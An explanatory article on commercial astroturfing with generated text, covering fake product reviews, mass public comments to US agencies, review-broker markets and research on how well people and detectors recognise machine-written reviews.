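# Commercial astroturfing with generated text: fake reviews, fake public comments and paid smear campaigns

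## What commercial astroturfing is and how it is done

Astroturfing is paid or organised speech disguised as the spontaneous opinion of independent people. Commercial astroturfing serves a business. A seller may pay for praise of its own products or attacks on a rival's, and an industry that dislikes a proposed regulation may send the regulator many letters that appear to come from ordinary citizens. The name plays on "grassroots", meaning politics that starts among ordinary people, and AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. Lloyd Bentsen, then a US senator from Texas, made the joke in 1985 about a large volume of cards and letters promoting the insurance industry's interests, which he also called "generated mail".

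"Generated text" now refers more narrowly to text written by a language model, a program that learned to write by predicting words in a large body of writing. Language models have made the text used in astroturfing much cheaper to produce, but astroturfing requires more than text, and it flourished for decades without these programs.

Astroturfing deceives people about the source of a message more than about its content, so every factual statement in an astroturfed letter can be true. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) locates the deception in the "who" and "why" of communication. Many people seem to have independently offered their own opinions, but a single actor may be behind them all. Edward Walker, a sociologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who studies the firms that organise such campaigns, gave three marks of astroturfing in an interview with Henry Farrell: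 heavy incentives to take part, a show of mass support that hides one sponsor or a small group of sponsors, and outright forgery or misrepresentation. Incentives alone are the weakest of these marks, because people can accept money and still say what they think.

### Lawful neighbours

A review that discloses the writer's connection to the business is not disguised, just as an advertisement that names its sponsor is not. In their guidance, staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, say that employees may review their employer's products if they make the connection clear, and that a phrase as short as "my company's" can be enough. Businesses may also reward customers for reviews if the reward does not depend on whether the review is positive or negative, but hiding the reward can still break the law.

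Form letters are another practice close to astroturfing. An association drafts a letter, and members who agree with it send it under their own names. The letters use template text, which is prewritten text that senders copy or vary by swapping in set phrases. When an organisation directs many such letters at a government agency, it is running a mass comment campaign, which is lawful if the named people agreed to it. *Tips for Submitting Effective Comments*, a public guide hosted by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes form letters as something that industry associations, labor unions and conservation groups all use.

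Some customers ask a language model to word an opinion they already hold. Someone who bought a kettle, found that it leaked and had a chatbot write the complaint is neither working for anyone nor pretending to be someone else. The criteria in the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) are whether the reviewer exists, whether they had any experience with the product, and whether the review describes that experience truthfully, not who or what wrote the text. The law firm FBT Gibbons' *FTC's New Rule on Consumer Reviews* finds it unclear how the rule applies to generated reviews that draw on real customer feedback. The kettle owner's review would also fail the test of truthfulness if the chatbot added that the kettle had burnt their hand when it had not.

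Some campaigns are neither clearly honest organising nor clearly fake. Jakesch et al. (2021), in *Trend Alert*, studied organisers who directed supporters to post political messages on Twitter during an Indian general election. The researchers had little doubt that the supporters meant what they posted, but did not regard the campaigns as grassroots movements. They contrast the Indian case with Michael Bloomberg's US presidential campaign, which hired people to post its messages. Twitter suspended the hired posters' accounts. Corporate campaigns are similarly hard to classify when they mobilise employees or customers who have a stake in the outcome. Walker advises consultants to find people with an independent interest in the cause and to be open about the client and the funding. Under the definition used here, a campaign that follows this advice is not astroturfing, however much the client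 spends.

### The four parts of a fake opinion

A fake opinion needs a text and an identity to appear under, such as a person's name or a website account. Someone has to submit it where it can have an effect, such as on a product page or in an agency's file of public comments. They also have to try to keep it from being removed, because platforms and agencies take down at least some of what they recognise as fake.

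Writing the text can be a small part of the work of astroturfing, as one small political case shows. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (2010) recounts how nine fake Twitter accounts produced 929 tweets in 138 minutes, all linking to a website that smeared a candidate in a Massachusetts special election. The accounts provided false identities, and the tweets were targeted by mentioning users who had already shown an interest in the election. Those users might then pass the link on to their own followers, who would receive it from someone they knew.

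Businesses have long been able to buy these parts separately. In *Serf and Turf*, Wang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) collected the records of two Chinese websites where customers posted small paid jobs that broke other sites' rules. On the larger one, Zhubajie, about 169,000 workers had submitted 6.3 million pieces of work, of which customers accepted 3.5 million. The most common order was for new accounts on a website, at 39 percent of campaigns, compared with 23 percent for forum posts. Customers mostly wanted the accounts to make young websites and online games look busy, so an account was worth paying for even if it never posted anything. According to the paper, hired people were hard to stop because many defences of the time looked for automated behaviour.

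A language model directly supplies only one item on the list, the text. It also helps indirectly with avoiding removal, because a thousand differently worded messages are harder to recognise as one campaign than a thousand copies. Templates with interchangeable phrases achieved the same effect more crudely. An AI agent, a model with tools to operate websites, can also do some of the posting, but it still needs accounts or names from elsewhere to post under.

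A message written by a model is not necessarily part of a campaign. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) therefore combines software that estimates whether a text is generated with information on who posted, when, and on what topic. More text also does not guarantee more influence. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) finds that generative AI can raise both the quantity and the quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether those campaigns change public opinion.

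### The people in the trade

The client is usually the business that stands to gain. Clients with a political problem tend to hire public affairs consultants, firms that mobilise public support for their clients. Walker (2012), in *Grass-Roots Mobilization, by Corporate America*, estimated that 40 percent of Fortune 500 companies used such consultants and that the industry took in $1 billion a year. Walker (2014), in *Corporate grassroots*, reports that individual corporations are the consultants' main source of business. These figures are old, and they do not measure astroturfing because they cover all the consultants' work, much of which is open and lawful.

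Consultants sell services such as advertisements, letter drives, ghostwritten blogs and "intercepts", which are staged meetings with legislators that look unplanned. They also set up front groups, which have a public-spirited name and a corporate sponsor. Citizens for Fire Safety, for example, was backed by companies that made flame-retardant chemicals. Walker told Farrell that Working Families for Wal-Mart misrepresented the fact that Walmart was its only funder. Walker also said that watchdogs or opponents very often expose such efforts, which leaves the client worse off than before.

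Review brokers are middlemen who recruit people to post product reviews for sellers in return for refunds or fees. One retailer told the FTC that brokers approach customers, teach them to write fake reviews and avoid detection, and connect them with people who operate fake accounts.

Other suppliers provide a single part, and many of their customers have nothing to do with astroturfing:

- Content farms pay people to write large amounts of cheap text to order. They compete most directly with language models, mainly on price.
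- Lead generators collect people's contact details, often in exchange for offers, and sell them. A list of real names and addresses gives a comment campaign its identities, whether or not the people on it agreed to anything.
- Advocacy platforms are software that campaigners buy to find supporters and send messages to officials in those supporters' names. One of them, CiviClick, advertises itself as "AI-powered".

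The money often passes through intermediaries. Wang and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a customer pays an agent, the agent divides the campaign into small tasks, and workers send back screenshots or links as proof. The agent pays the workers only after the customer has checked the proof. The two websites kept 20 percent. With this arrangement, a customer can avoid meeting the people who write or post, and can later say they never met.

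### Notice and comment

Much of the astroturfing aimed at government in the United States exploits a procedure called notice and comment. A federal agency publishes a proposed rule, gives anyone a set period to respond, often 30 days, and must consider the responses before it issues the final version. Most agencies collect comments through a shared website, regulations.gov.

The agency has to weigh the substance of comments. Protect Democracy's *What Makes an Effective Public Comment* (2025) says that specific and substantive comments are more likely to require a response. If the agency fails to address such comments adequately, members of the public may challenge the rule in court, according to Super Lawyers' *How To Give the Government Feedback*. The number of comments has no comparable legal force. The guide on the NRC website says that "the comment process is not a vote", and the Environmental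 Protection Agency (EPA) uses almost the same words, adding that one well-supported comment may outweigh a thousand form letters. In *How Many Comments is a Lot* (2026), Marcum and Paine, two former federal officials who used to read and answer comments, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act, the law behind the system, does not require agencies to consider volume.

Campaigns keep producing floods of near-identical comments even though, in principle, these should achieve very little. Marcum and Paine counted an average of 46,000 published comments a year on regulations.gov rulemakings from 2000 to 2007, about 279,000 a year from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A small number of proposals with very large responses account for most of the total. The count excludes the Federal Communications Commission, which runs its own system and received over 20 million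 comments on net neutrality in 2017. Floods on this scale also occurred before language models were available to write them. The EPA's Clean Power Plan drew over 4 million comments in 2014, according to the Center for Progressive Reform.

Press coverage is part of the explanation. Marcum and Paine observe that a proposal with more than 100,000 comments can attract a lot of coverage, and the total serves as a rough measure of support or opposition even if few of the comments contain anything an agency can use. Officials also read the news, and the EPA's own advice acknowledges that public support or opposition "may help guide important public policies".

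Walker told Farrell that a large volume of letters also helps a policymaker who already wants to side with an interest, because the policymaker can point to the letters and appear to be answering constituents. This works best on officials who depend on votes or local goodwill, and many regulators outside Washington have politicians on their boards. A Southern California air quality board rejected two rules on gas appliances in June 2025 after receiving tens of thousands of emails, and many members cited concerned citizens. Legal Planet's *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments* concludes that the emails had some influence, though the board members' remarks cannot show how many votes the emails changed.

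A writer at the Center for Progressive Reform makes a respectable argument that agencies should take mass expressions of public preference more seriously, and Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* objects to treating ordinary mass comments as fraudulent. Both positions depend on being able to tell which comments are real, and giving more weight to the number of comments also increases the incentive to fake them.

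### Three questions for every case

The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* summarises a report by Steven Balla and colleagues that keeps three things apart: comments that arrive in unusual numbers, comments in the name of people who did not submit them, and comments that software produced. News coverage often runs these together as "bots" or "fake comments". It helps to put the same separate questions to product reviews and smear campaigns as well:

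1. Were the speakers fake? They were if the person does not exist, never agreed to the message, or never had the experience it describes.
2. Did a language model write the text? Template text does not count, even if software assembled it.
3. Who paid, and did the audience know?

An invented example shows how the answers can differ. A company makes garden trampolines, and a federal agency proposes a rule requiring a safety net on every trampoline. The company hires a consultant without telling the agency, which then receives the following comments, all opposing the rule.

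| Comments | Fake speakers? | Generated text? | Who paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 customers read a prewritten letter and agree to send it | No | No | The company |
| 1,000 customers agree to object, and a language model words each letter differently | No | Yes | The company |
| 1,000 copies of the prewritten letter carry names from a lead generator's list, and nobody asked the people | Yes | No | The company |
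| One gymnastics coach has a chatbot tidy up a comment about nets | No | Yes | Nobody |

The copies with names from the list are falsely attributed comments, the most serious abuse in the table, and they involve no language model. The coach is an ordinary citizen using a writing aid. The customers' letters are harder to classify. Every signature is genuine, but the company has hidden its role in the letters, and the varied wording makes one campaign look as if a thousand people had each decided independently to write.

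A perfect detector of generated text would flag the coach and the reworded letters but miss all the falsely attributed comments. Phoning a sample of the people named would catch those. Neither check would reveal that the trampoline company paid, because that requires the consultant's contract or invoices. The best evidence on who paid therefore usually comes from prosecutors, courts and reporters who have obtained documents.

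## Can readers or software recognise generated reviews and comments?

In most tests since 2017, people asked to tell generated text from human writing have done about as well as they would have by guessing. Software can do far better, but mainly on text that resembles its training data. Every detector also labels some human-written texts as generated; these errors are called false positives.

### Tests before ChatGPT

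Models much weaker than today's could write a passable restaurant review. Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, trained a small neural network on 617,000 five-star reviews from Yelp. The network wrote one character at a time, choosing each from the characters that tended to come next in the training reviews. A second program then swapped the food words to suit the restaurant. The resulting reviews were plain, and one began, "I love this place. I have been going here for years".

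Yao and colleagues paid US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to pick out the fakes. Each of 600 surveys showed 20 reviews of one restaurant, up to five of which came from the network. With the reviews that fooled people best, precision (the share of flagged reviews that were generated) was 40.6 percent, and recall (the share of generated reviews that were flagged) was 16.2 percent. Flagging at random would have given a precision of about 12.5 percent, since on average one review in eight was generated. The readers therefore did better than chance, but they still missed about five out of six generated reviews. In a further 400 surveys, readers rated the usefulness of the reviews they believed were real on a scale of 1 to 5. The generated ones averaged 3.15 and the real ones 3.28.

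Software of the time could not reliably recognise generated reviews. Yao and colleagues built a classifier that measured 77 features of a review's language, such as sentence length and the share of positive words. Against the hardest generated reviews, its recall was 58.37 percent, well above that of the readers, but its precision was only 18.48 percent, so more than four in five of its flags were wrong. The classifier was at a disadvantage because it had learned from reviews that Yelp's own filter had marked as suspicious, most of which people had presumably written. The researchers also designed a detector specifically for text from networks like theirs, but it required the website to have some of the attacker's generated reviews already.

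In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, Weiss studied the same question for public comments to government. In October 2019 the responsible federal agency was collecting comments on Idaho's request to add work requirements to Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Weiss further trained the smallest version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, on 18,896 comments about similar proposals in 17 states. The model produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant.

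A program submitted the generated comments over four days, and they made up 55.3 percent of the 1,810 comments the agency received. When the comment period closed, Weiss told the agency which comments were generated and withdrew them. The program only had to fill in a text box and press a button, so it did not need the identities that posting fake opinions usually requires.

Weiss then ran a recognition test with 108 people who had each first sorted at least five out of six easy examples correctly. Each judged 20 comments from a pool that was half generated and half from other commenters. They were right 49.63 percent of the time, and nobody scored above 15 out of 20. They correctly identified 31.11 percent of the generated comments and 66.67 percent of the others. Weiss had rejected about half of the generated comments he read, so the judges saw the better ones. They spent an average of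 13.5 seconds on each comment, and an official who knows Medicaid and has more time might do better.

People not only failed to spot generated comments but also mistook human comments for generated ones. Most judges thought the bot had written three human comments: one that said "WORK REQUIREMENTS ARE ILLEGAL", one that misspelt Medicaid, and one that still contained the words "Insert Comment Here", probably left over from an advocacy group's form. None of those who saw a generated comment from a supposed "physician and health educator" recognised it as generated. Readers could not have learned from the comment's style that the physician did not exist.

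Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, professors of government at Cornell University, describe an experiment on state legislators in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. In 2020, student assistants wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control, policing and taxes. The researchers gave these letters to GPT-3, GPT-2's successor, as examples and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails, some written by students and some by the model, to about 7,200 legislators and counted the replies, rather than asking the legislators to guess which emails were generated.

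Legislators answered 15.4 percent of the generated emails and 17.3 percent of the human ones, according to *Lawmakers struggle to differentiate AI and human emails* (Blackwood, 2023). The gap was statistically significant but varied by subject. Reply rates were almost the same on gun control and health, but on policing, reproductive rights and taxes they were lower for generated emails, by at most about four percentage points.

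A reply is weak evidence that anyone believed the letter. An office that acknowledges every email would answer generated and human-written emails alike, which would narrow the gap in reply rates even if staff suspected some were fake. More than four in five emails of either kind got no reply, which is just as ambiguous. The human-written emails weren't from constituents either, because students had written them to order. The experiment therefore compared two kinds of fake letter, and the generated kind worked nearly as well as the human-written kind.

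Some legislators recognised the generated emails and told the researchers how. One email opened, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father". Others lacked any local detail, and some legislators said their districts were so small that they could spot a fake from the name alone. Checking names requires knowing the constituents, and would catch a letter a student wrote under a false name as easily as one a model generated. Kreps and Kriner expected members of Congress to find this harder because they represent far more people.

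### Readers since GPT-4

In a 2024 study, generated restaurant reviews seemed more human to readers than real ones. Kovács (2024), in *The Turing test of online reviews*, took Yelp reviews from 2019, before models like GPT-4 existed, and had GPT-4 write 100 counterparts about the same restaurants in a similar style and length. AAU's *AI Can Write a More Believable Restaurant Review Than a Human Can* describes how 151 people tried to tell the two apart, with a bonus for anyone who got at least 16 out of 20 right. Six people earned the bonus, compared with about one expected from guessing, so a few participants may have had some skill, though hardly enough to protect a website from fake reviews.

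Kovács gave a second group a five-point scale from "most likely human" to "most likely AI". They recognised human reviews about half the time and generated ones about a third of the time. They were more confident when they mistook a generated review for a human one. Younger people did somewhat better, but education and expertise in AI made no difference.

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, repeated the exercise with Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. A sample of 288 British adults, recruited to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity, judged the same 50 reviews, half from Amazon and half generated by OpenAI's o1 model. They were right 50.82 percent of the time. Their average confidence was 67 percent, and the more confident participants were no more accurate than the rest. Accuracy rose slightly over the 50 reviews and levelled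 off at around 51.5 percent.

An accuracy of 50 percent suggests people flipping coins, but the answers behind it show a different habit.

| Test | Human text judged human | Generated text judged human |
|---|---|---|
| Weiss, Medicaid comments | 67% | 69% |
| Kovács, restaurant reviews, second study | about 50% | about 67% |
| Meng and colleagues, Amazon reviews | 66% | 64% |

In the Medicaid and Amazon tests, people answered "human" about two times in three, whether a person wrote the text or software generated it. On a website where nearly every review is human-written, a reader who judged this way would be right about two times in three and would wrongly reject about a third of the human-written reviews.

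Star ratings explain some of the suspicion. Meng and colleagues found that people tended to judge reviews with high ratings to be fake, whether they were real or generated. Generated complaints fooled them more often than generated praise. If this holds more widely, readers are less likely to spot a business's fake attacks on its rivals than its fake praise for itself. However, the finding is based on only 25 reviews of each kind, all from one product category.

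Kovács and Meng's team both took care to make the generated reviews resemble real ones, and a paid campaign has good reason to do the same. Careless output would be easier to spot. But models have improved considerably since o1, and there is little reason to expect newer ones to write reviews that are easier to recognise.

### Chatbots and trained detectors

Evidence from early 2025 suggests that chatbots are not much help in recognising generated reviews. Meng and colleagues showed the same 50 reviews to seven leading models, three times each, and report accuracies from 35.6 to 50 percent. On average, the models caught about 9 percent of the generated reviews, compared with 36 percent for people. Grok-3 scored 50 percent by labelling every review as real. The o1 model, which had written the generated reviews, identified them correctly once in 75 attempts. DeepSeek-R1 caught the most, at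 31 percent, but also labelled most of the real reviews as generated.

These chatbots had no special training for the job. To make a purpose-built detector, developers show a program thousands of texts labelled as human or generated, and the program adjusts itself until its answers mostly match the labels. The developers then test it on texts they have held back. They often report the result as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

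F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, or 0 to 100 percent, and stays close to the lower of precision and recall. A detector that flags one generated review in ten and never flags a human one has a precision of 100 percent and a recall of 10 percent. The ordinary average of the two is 55 percent, but F1 is 18 percent. Researchers can also calculate F1 for the human texts and average the two F1 scores.

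Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, used six language models to generate about 78,000 reviews of businesses from summaries of real Google reviews. The real reviews all predated 2018, so the researchers could be confident that people had written them. They trained a detector on part of this collection, and it achieved an F1 score of 99.98 percent on the part they had held back.

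The detector did much worse when Schäfer and colleagues tested it on an outside collection of human and generated texts. Its F1 score was 41 percent on film reviews, 36 percent on news articles and 30 percent on Reddit posts. Another detector, which the researchers had trained on news, labelled every Google review as generated, including all those that people had written.

However, a detector trained on all four kinds of text scored above 95 percent on each. A review website could train such a detector on plenty of its own human reviews, at least from the years before language models were common. It would have more trouble finding the right generated reviews, because it cannot know which models its fakers use or what instructions they give.

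New models were less of a problem for detection than new kinds of text. Schäfer and colleagues tested their Google detector on reviews from three models that were new to it, and F1 stayed above 99 percent, even on reviews of health apps. But they generated these reviews with the same 50 sets of instructions as before. They acknowledge that the detector may have learned to recognise traces of those instructions, in which case it could do much worse on reviews generated with different ones.

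Short reviews are also harder to classify because they give a detector less text to work with. Most reviews in the collection are 100 to 300 words long. On Google reviews by the unfamiliar models, F1 fell from 99.94 percent for texts of that length to 99.37 percent for texts of 20 to 100 words. Both scores are excellent, but the lower one corresponds to roughly ten times as many mistakes. Many real reviews are even shorter. In the sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews that Meng and colleagues examined, the average was 30 words, and one in ten had fewer than four.

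The software also did worse on positive reviews than on negative ones, while Meng and colleagues found the opposite for readers. The detector trained on film reviews, for example, scored 56 percent on positive Google reviews and 63 percent on negative ones. This matters to review websites because most of the fake reviews that sellers pay for are positive.

Testing detectors on generated reviews from real websites would be better, but someone first has to identify those reviews. Schäfer and colleagues list Yang's (2025) collection of Amazon reviews, 1,116 of which were labelled by hand as generated. If people are as bad at recognising generated reviews as the experiments suggest, many such labels could be wrong, and a detector that agrees with them may only have learned to guess as people do.

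### How many flags are wrong

Even a detector with low error rates can produce many wrong flags when generated reviews are rare. Suppose 300 of a website's 10,000 reviews (3 percent) are generated, and a detector catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would correctly flag 270 reviews and wrongly flag 97, so about 26 percent of its flags would be wrong.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
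|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Human-written | 97 | 9,603 | 9,700 |
| Total | 367 | 9,633 | 10,000 |

About a quarter of the flags, 97 out of 367, are errors. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of human reviews, but there are 9,700 of them. If only 30 of the 10,000 reviews were generated, it would catch 27 and wrongly flag about 100, so nearly four in five flags would be errors.

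The share of generated text in a test therefore affects how good a detector looks. In a test with 5,000 generated and 5,000 human reviews, this detector would flag 4,500 of the generated reviews and 50 of the human ones, for an F1 score on generated text of 94 percent. On the website in the example, the same detector has a precision of 74 percent and an F1 score of 81 percent because the mixture of reviews is different. A business that buys a detector because of its published F1 score needs to ask what mixture was used in the test.

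A single accuracy figure can mislead even more. In their Brookings article, Kreps and Kriner mention research in which software recognised generated text with an accuracy of close to 90 percent. If that software misjudged one in ten generated texts and one in ten human texts, then on the same website it would catch 270 generated reviews but also flag 970 human ones, and 78 percent of its flags would be wrong.

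False positives also distort estimates of how much generated text a website contains. Counting the 367 flags would give an estimate of 3.7 percent when the true share was 3 percent. On a website with no generated reviews, the same detector would still flag 100 out of 10,000, for an estimate of 1 percent. Researchers can correct for this if they know the false positive rate on that kind of text, for instance from running the detector on reviews written before language models were available.

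A quarter of the flags are wrong. That is a good rate if a person then checks each flagged account's history and purchases, because the detector has cut the number of reviews to check from 10,000 to 367. If the website deletes every flagged review, 97 customers lose honest reviews, perhaps without learning why. Automatic deletion would be worse at a federal agency, which must consider the comments it receives.

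### Why generated does not mean fake

Even the 270 correct flags show only that a review was generated, not that it was fake. In the experiments, every generated review was fake because none came from a customer, and Meng and colleagues told participants to mark human-written reviews as "Real" and generated ones as "Fake". On a real website, whether a review was generated and whether it is fake are separate questions. Schäfer and colleagues treat them as different tasks, with one kind of software looking for traces of a language model and another looking for signs of deception, whoever did the writing.

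Some established reviewers now appear to write with a model's help. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, studied Yelp restaurant reviews and Amazon product reviews, partly by following the same reviewers as their detected use of AI changed. These people were already posting reviews, so the simplest explanation is that many had started using a new writing tool. The study cannot show that all of them were honest customers, since paid reviewers can use the same tool, and its detector will have made some mistakes.

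Knight and colleagues also found that readers rated reviews lower when the reviewers used AI, mainly when the reviewer had no expert badge. Readers may therefore react to something in the style of generated text even though they cannot reliably identify it. If so, an honest customer's review may have less influence when a chatbot writes it.

Complaints like the kettle owner's are an honest use of generated text. A bank customer who is uncomfortable writing formal English can have a chatbot turn notes about a fee charged twice into a clear letter, and the bank can check the two payments against its records. A regulator that discarded every complaint its detector flagged would lose this one and tend to lose others from people who find writing difficult.

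A detector of generated text would also miss a review that a broker's recruit writes by hand in return for a refund. Meng and colleagues conclude that review websites need trustworthy proof of purchase. This would stop a campaign that only generates text, but not the recruit, who really did buy the product. To stop the recruit, the website needs evidence of the refund, which the seller, broker and recruit usually handle outside the website.

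For government consultations, Weiss suggested sending each commenter a code by email or phone and accepting the comment only when the commenter enters the code. Weiss acknowledged that a well-funded campaign could obtain enough addresses and numbers to get around this. The requirement would also rule out anonymous comments, unless the agency accepted them separately and marked them as unverified. But the agency could see which comments shared contact details, and investigators could try to trace those details even if every comment were worded differently.

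## Fake product reviews: how the trade works and how many are machine-written

Sellers were buying fake reviews in bulk before language models could write convincing ones. The best documented market is on Facebook, where Amazon sellers recruit real shoppers to buy their products and review them favorably. In 2019 and 2020, economists had research assistants join the private recruiting groups and note which products sellers wanted reviewed. The economists then tracked those products on Amazon.

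### How a seller buys a review

A typical deal had four steps:

1. The seller posted a picture of the product in a Facebook group and asked for reviews. Interested members replied by private message.
2. The recruit bought the product on Amazon with their own money and their own account.
3. The recruit posted a five-star review. Sellers encouraged long, detailed reviews with photos.
4. Once the review was up, the seller refunded the price through PayPal. Sellers of about 15 percent of the products also paid a fee, usually a few dollars.

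Someone who ordered a $33 humidifier this way got it free if they gave it five stars. According to *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (2024), which uses the same data, the sellers in these groups bought only positive reviews.

Between March and October 2020, about 23 such groups were active on an average day. Each had about 16,000 members and received 568 requests a day, or roughly 13,000 across all groups, although many were probably repeat posts for the same products. Facebook occasionally deleted groups, but new ones soon appeared.

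Review brokers recruit reviewers for many sellers. *Understanding Underground Incentivized Review Services* (2021) describes these reviewers, known as "jennies", who belonged to six of the recruiters' Facebook groups on average. Three-quarters of them first found the trade through targeted advertisements on Facebook. After they clicked on one offer of free products, they saw more on both Facebook and Instagram. The market has survived several rounds of deletions. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026), a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes markets for fake Amazon and Google reviews that still operate openly, often through Facebook.

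### What the seller gets

The economists' sample contained about 1,500 products whose sellers were recruiting reviewers between October 2019 and June 2020. Almost none came from well-known brands, but most weren't new or unpopular. Sellers recruited reviewers for only 94 of the products in their first month on Amazon, and the average rating when recruitment began was already 4.4 stars, perhaps with the help of earlier campaigns.

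After recruitment began, the average rating in a week's new reviews rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 to 20 units a week. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results and were still benefiting two months after the campaign ended.

These before-and-after figures overstate the reviews' effect, because some of the extra sales were the recruits' own orders and many sellers cut prices and bought more advertising at the same time. Stronger evidence comes from a short period when Amazon changed how it deleted reviews. That change altered some products' ratings for reasons unrelated to their sellers' other marketing, and the economists concluded from it that manipulated ratings cause a large increase in sales.

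After sellers stopped recruiting people to write reviews, the share of one-star reviews on their products rose by about 70 percent. The increase was sharpest for products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days, and two months later more than a fifth of those products' ratings were one-star. Some theorists have suggested that bought reviews could be harmless, especially for new products. Few people buy a good new product that has no reviews, so it gets none, and a seller who pays for the first few may only be getting it a fair chance, much as an advertiser does. If that were the usual case, later customers should have been satisfied.

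In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) simulated the market with and without fake reviews, using observations of products that buy reviews and a survey of how common shoppers think fake reviews are. In their simulations, fake reviews led consumers to make worse purchases and moved sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones.

Amazon found many of the bought reviews, but only after most sellers had already benefited from them. It eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews of products in the Facebook sample, compared with 23 percent for competing products. The median deleted review had been up for 53 days, while the median recruitment campaign lasted six days.

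### Why a "verified purchase" can be a paid review

Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label means that the reviewer bought the product on Amazon. In the Facebook trade, reviewers did buy the product but later got a refund through PayPal, which the label didn't show. The reviews that Amazon deleted were about as likely to carry the label as the ones it kept.

*Confounds and Overestimations in Fake Review Detection* (2021) lists two ways besides refunds to get the label onto a misleading review, both of which journalists have uncovered. Some companies send parcels to random addresses registered with Amazon accounts, which creates a purchase for a fake review to refer to. Others take over the reviews of a different product, so genuine praise for one item appears under another.

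The reviewers recruited through Facebook were real people who had received the product, but the seller had decided their verdict in advance and paid them without readers knowing. These deals took place before ChatGPT existed. Although a language model could have saved the recruits a few minutes of typing, their main contribution was an ordinary Amazon account with a purchase on it.

### Generated reviews: the academic evidence

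Most estimates of how many reviews are machine-generated come from running a detector on a sample, so they are subject to the detector's errors. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) used no detector in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*. They reasoned that if businesses use language models to fake reviews, reviews should change just after the models become better or cheaper.

They used 13.8 million reviews of 136,750 companies on Trustpilot, a website for reviewing businesses, from 2023 and 2024. In those two years they identified ten dates on which OpenAI released a new model or cut a price, and compared the seven days before each date with the seven days after. Trustpilot marks some reviews as verified, which means that it can connect them to a confirmed transaction or experience. Since these are harder to fake, the researchers used them to measure whatever else was going on at the time:

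effect = (unverified after − unverified before) − (verified after − verified before)

If the share of one-star reviews rises from 40 to 41 percent among unverified reviews and from 10 to 10.4 percent among verified ones, the effect is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 percentage points. Anything that changes both shares equally, such as a bad week for parcel deliveries, cancels out.

The real effects were smaller and suggested attacks rather than praise. Among unverified reviews, the average share of one-star reviews rose by 0.34 percentage points relative to verified ones, and the share of five-star reviews fell by 0.46 points. New models, not price cuts, produced the change, which was strongest three to five days after the event and then faded.

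Lerman and colleagues think businesses most likely used the new models to attack competitors. They add that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise, which would leave the fake attacks more visible. Some of the complaints may also be honest, even those without a verified purchase, because a better chatbot could have made it easier for dissatisfied customers to write them.

The researchers expected generated reviews to resemble one another more than human ones do, but they found no significant change in the similarity, length or total number of reviews. They did find signs of bursts in which one company received 20 to 99 unverified reviews in a day, again with a peak about three days after the event. This suggests that some people fake reviews with language models, but nobody identified any individual review as generated.

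The method also measures only the response to each new model. It would not detect a business that had been generating reviews at a steady rate all along, or reviews that Trustpilot had already removed. Lerman and colleagues therefore say they cannot estimate how many reviews on the site are generated.

### Counts by companies that sell detection

The widely quoted totals come from three companies whose business is detecting fraud or generated text, so they benefit when the problem looks large. Pangram Labs, which sells a detector, published its count in *Three percent of front-page Amazon reviews are now AI-generated* (Spero, 2025). The Transparency Company, which uses its own software to look for fake reviews, announced its results in *$300 Billion in Estimated Annual Consumer Harm Linked to Fake Reviews*. DoubleVerify, which sells fraud protection to advertisers, gave its findings to Fortune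 for *Generative AI is accelerating the spread of fake reviews and malicious apps* (Lazzaro, 2024).

| Company | Sample | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram Labs | 30,000 front-page reviews of 500 best-selling Amazon products | 909 generated (3%) | Spero |
| The Transparency Company | 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services | Nearly 14% highly suspicious or likely fake | The Transparency Company |
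| DoubleVerify | Reviews in phone and television app stores | Tens of thousands generated, promoting thousands of malicious apps | Lazzaro |

Pangram's figure is the easiest to interpret because its sample is clearly defined. It covers the reviews that shoppers see first on very popular products, which may differ from the millions further down. If the detector wrongly flagged even 1 percent of human-written reviews, about 300 of the 909 flags would be false positives.

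Spero reports that 93 percent of the flagged reviews had the "Verified Purchase" label, and takes this as a sign that the label is no longer reliable. It could equally mean, as Spero also notes, that most of these reviews came from real customers who had help with the wording. Among flagged reviews, 74 percent gave five stars, compared with 59 percent of the rest. Paid praise would produce that difference, but so would satisfied customers who use a chatbot because they can't think of much to say.

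The Transparency Company's 14 percent estimate covers fake reviews of all kinds. ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* reports that the company classed 2.3 million reviews, about 3 percent of the 73 million, as partly or entirely machine-generated. Even if all of those were fake, more than three-quarters of the suspicious reviews would have no identified connection with a language model. The company's algorithms are proprietary, so outsiders can't check either number.

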